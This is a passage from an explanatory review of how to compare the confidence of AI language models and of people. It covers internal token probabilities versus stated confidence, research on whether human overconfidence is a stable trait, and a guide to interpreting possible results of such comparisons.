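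The same answers had an average probability of 15 percent after the bare question and 73 percent after the prompt that had originally produced them, a request for a best guess and the chance that it was right. The share of correct answers was the same in both cases, but the models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset with the first method and overconfident in all 20 with the second.

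One plausible reason is that an internal probability measures how likely the model is to write those exact words next. If a model is likely to answer a bare question with "The capital of France is Paris", then "Paris" has a low probability as the first word, however reliably the model gets the answer right.

In Kim and Kang's results, internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did with one method and worse with another. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70, while internal probabilities had 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt. Steyvers and Peters's claim that internal probabilities consistently do better therefore doesn't hold for every method.

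Michael and colleagues compared the internal probabilities of GPT-4o and two Llama models with the confidence the models stated. The internal probabilities tended to be higher, and the stated figures were often slightly better calibrated. But the models had reasoned in writing before answering, which may have raised the internal probabilities. Once a model has written that the answer must be C, it will give "C" a very high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound.

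Internal probabilities are even less suitable for measuring a belief about a total score. If a model is almost certain to write "7" as its next word, its probabilities for the numbers from 0 to 10 will form a very narrow distribution. But a person who always answers "about 7" may still think that 5 or 9 is quite possible, and the model's stated distribution could also give those scores a substantial probability.

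Stated confidence is the fairer measure for comparing models with people, because both can give it in the same format. But stated figures are often rounded. In LifeEval, 91 percent of the chat models' stated figures were multiples of 5 percent, as people's often are, compared with 61 percent of the reasoning models' figures and fewer than 1 percent of the internal probabilities.

### A trait or a response to the situation?

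If models overestimate their Family Feud scores more than people do, it's tempting to conclude that models are overconfident by nature. Research on people is a reason for caution. Li and colleagues gave four ten-question tasks to 138 people, who on average made very different errors on each:

| Task | Estimated score | Actual score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess strangers' weights | 5.18 | 1.59 | 3.59 |
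| Predict baseball winners | 5.08 | 4.85 | 0.23 |
| Solve visual puzzles | 3.99 | 4.29 | −0.30 |
| Identify blurred images | 2.36 | 5.57 | −3.21 |

The same people look very overconfident in the first row and just as underconfident in the last. Each image had only two possible answers, so guessing would get about 5 right, but people thought they had got fewer than 3.

Average overconfidence can change from task to task while the most overconfident people stay the same, so Li and colleagues also checked whether individuals were consistent. The participants had done three of the tasks ten months earlier, and their overconfidence at the two times correlated at 0.17 to 0.46, depending on the task and measure. Their scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking correlated at 0.71 over the same period. When football fans made predictions a week apart, the correlations were 0.29 for overestimation,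 0.21 for overplacement and 0.49 for overprecision. Measurements of standard personality traits taken a week apart typically correlate at about 0.9.

Li and colleagues conclude that overconfidence isn't quite consistent enough to be a personality trait, though overprecision comes closest. They want researchers to look less for overconfident people and more for the situations that make people overconfident.

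Lawson and colleagues disagree. They report a "core overconfidence" that appears in all three forms and persists even when they minimize the correlations in accuracy between tasks. This matters because a person who is bad at several similar tasks could seem consistently overconfident just because they are consistently wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that studies with a single measure exaggerate consistency, but that objection applies less to Lawson and colleagues, who combined several forms of overconfidence.

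Genes seem to explain a modest part of why some people are more overconfident than others. Tymula (2025), in *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence*, estimates from 1,120 twins that overestimation is about 19 percent heritable and overplacement about 17 percent. Most of the remaining variation comes from influences specific to each individual. Twin studies usually count measurement error among these influences, so a measure that changes a lot from week to week will look less heritable than the underlying tendency.

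People and models could still differ consistently in average overconfidence, even if the individuals within each group ranked differently from task to task. But a researcher can only show such a difference by comparing the groups on several tasks, and models' overconfidence also varies with the task. The models that Michael and colleagues tested tended to be overconfident on law school puzzles and when judging whether prewritten answers were true. On science trivia and reading comprehension, all but the smallest were consistently underconfident.

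### A precedent: comparing people of different ages

*Overconfidence over the lifespan* is a useful example of how to compare groups, because Prims and Moore measured all three kinds of overconfidence and dealt with several of the problems above. Across five studies, nearly 2,000 people guessed the weights of ten strangers from photographs. They then gave a probability for every possible score, for themselves and for another randomly chosen participant.

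Prims and Moore randomly assigned people to an easy version, where a guess within 40 pounds counted as correct, or a hard version, where it had to be within 3 pounds. They argued that a claim about age groups is credible only if it holds at different levels of difficulty. Differences in skill didn't confound their comparison, because age had almost no correlation with scores in any of the studies. People and models are unlikely to have such similar scores.

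Older people did not overestimate themselves more than younger people. They overplaced themselves more in only one of the five studies, and Prims and Moore doubt that this result is general. But older people tended to be more certain. Across the first four studies, the correlation between age and certainty about other people's scores was 0.11, so age accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in that certainty. Difficulty mattered far more than age. In the fourth study, people overestimated their scores by 2.6 points on the hard version and underestimated them by 2.4 on the easy one.

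Older participants were more certain about other people's scores, and this brought them closer to the truth. Participants were, on average, underprecise about those scores. In the first study, they reported a variance of 2.8 on the easy version, when the real variance was 1.1. Older participants were also more certain about their own scores, but there people could be far too sure. In the fourth study, people were 34 percent sure that they had estimated their own score exactly, and they were right 12 percent of the time.

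Prims and Moore also worried that older people who do online surveys might be unusually sharp for their age, which would hide a real difference. For the fifth study they invited business school alumni of all ages and added a short intelligence test. Age still predicted certainty about others' scores, and controlling for the test results barely changed the effect. As a similar precaution, a study of models could repeat the comparison with models from other companies and generations.

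### Possible results and what they would support

The table shows how to interpret some possible results of a study like Moore's. The same reasoning applies if people and models are swapped.

| Result | What it would support | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Models overestimate more and score lower | Models' estimates were too high on this task | Both groups judge themselves by the same rule, but models found the questions harder |
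| Models overestimate more even when scores are equal | The groups judge their own scores differently | Different expectations beforehand, or different effects of rewards and wording |
| Models overestimate more, but people overplace more | Neither group is more overconfident overall | Differences in difficulty, or in who the "others" were |
| Models are more overprecise, with no other difference | Models' beliefs were too narrow for the benchmark | A benchmark with more spread for models, or an effect of the answer format |
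| Models are higher on all three measures | The tested models were more overconfident on this task | An unusual choice of models, questions or prompt |
| The groups' averages are about the same | Neither group had a large average disadvantage | Too few models, or models with opposite errors that cancel out |
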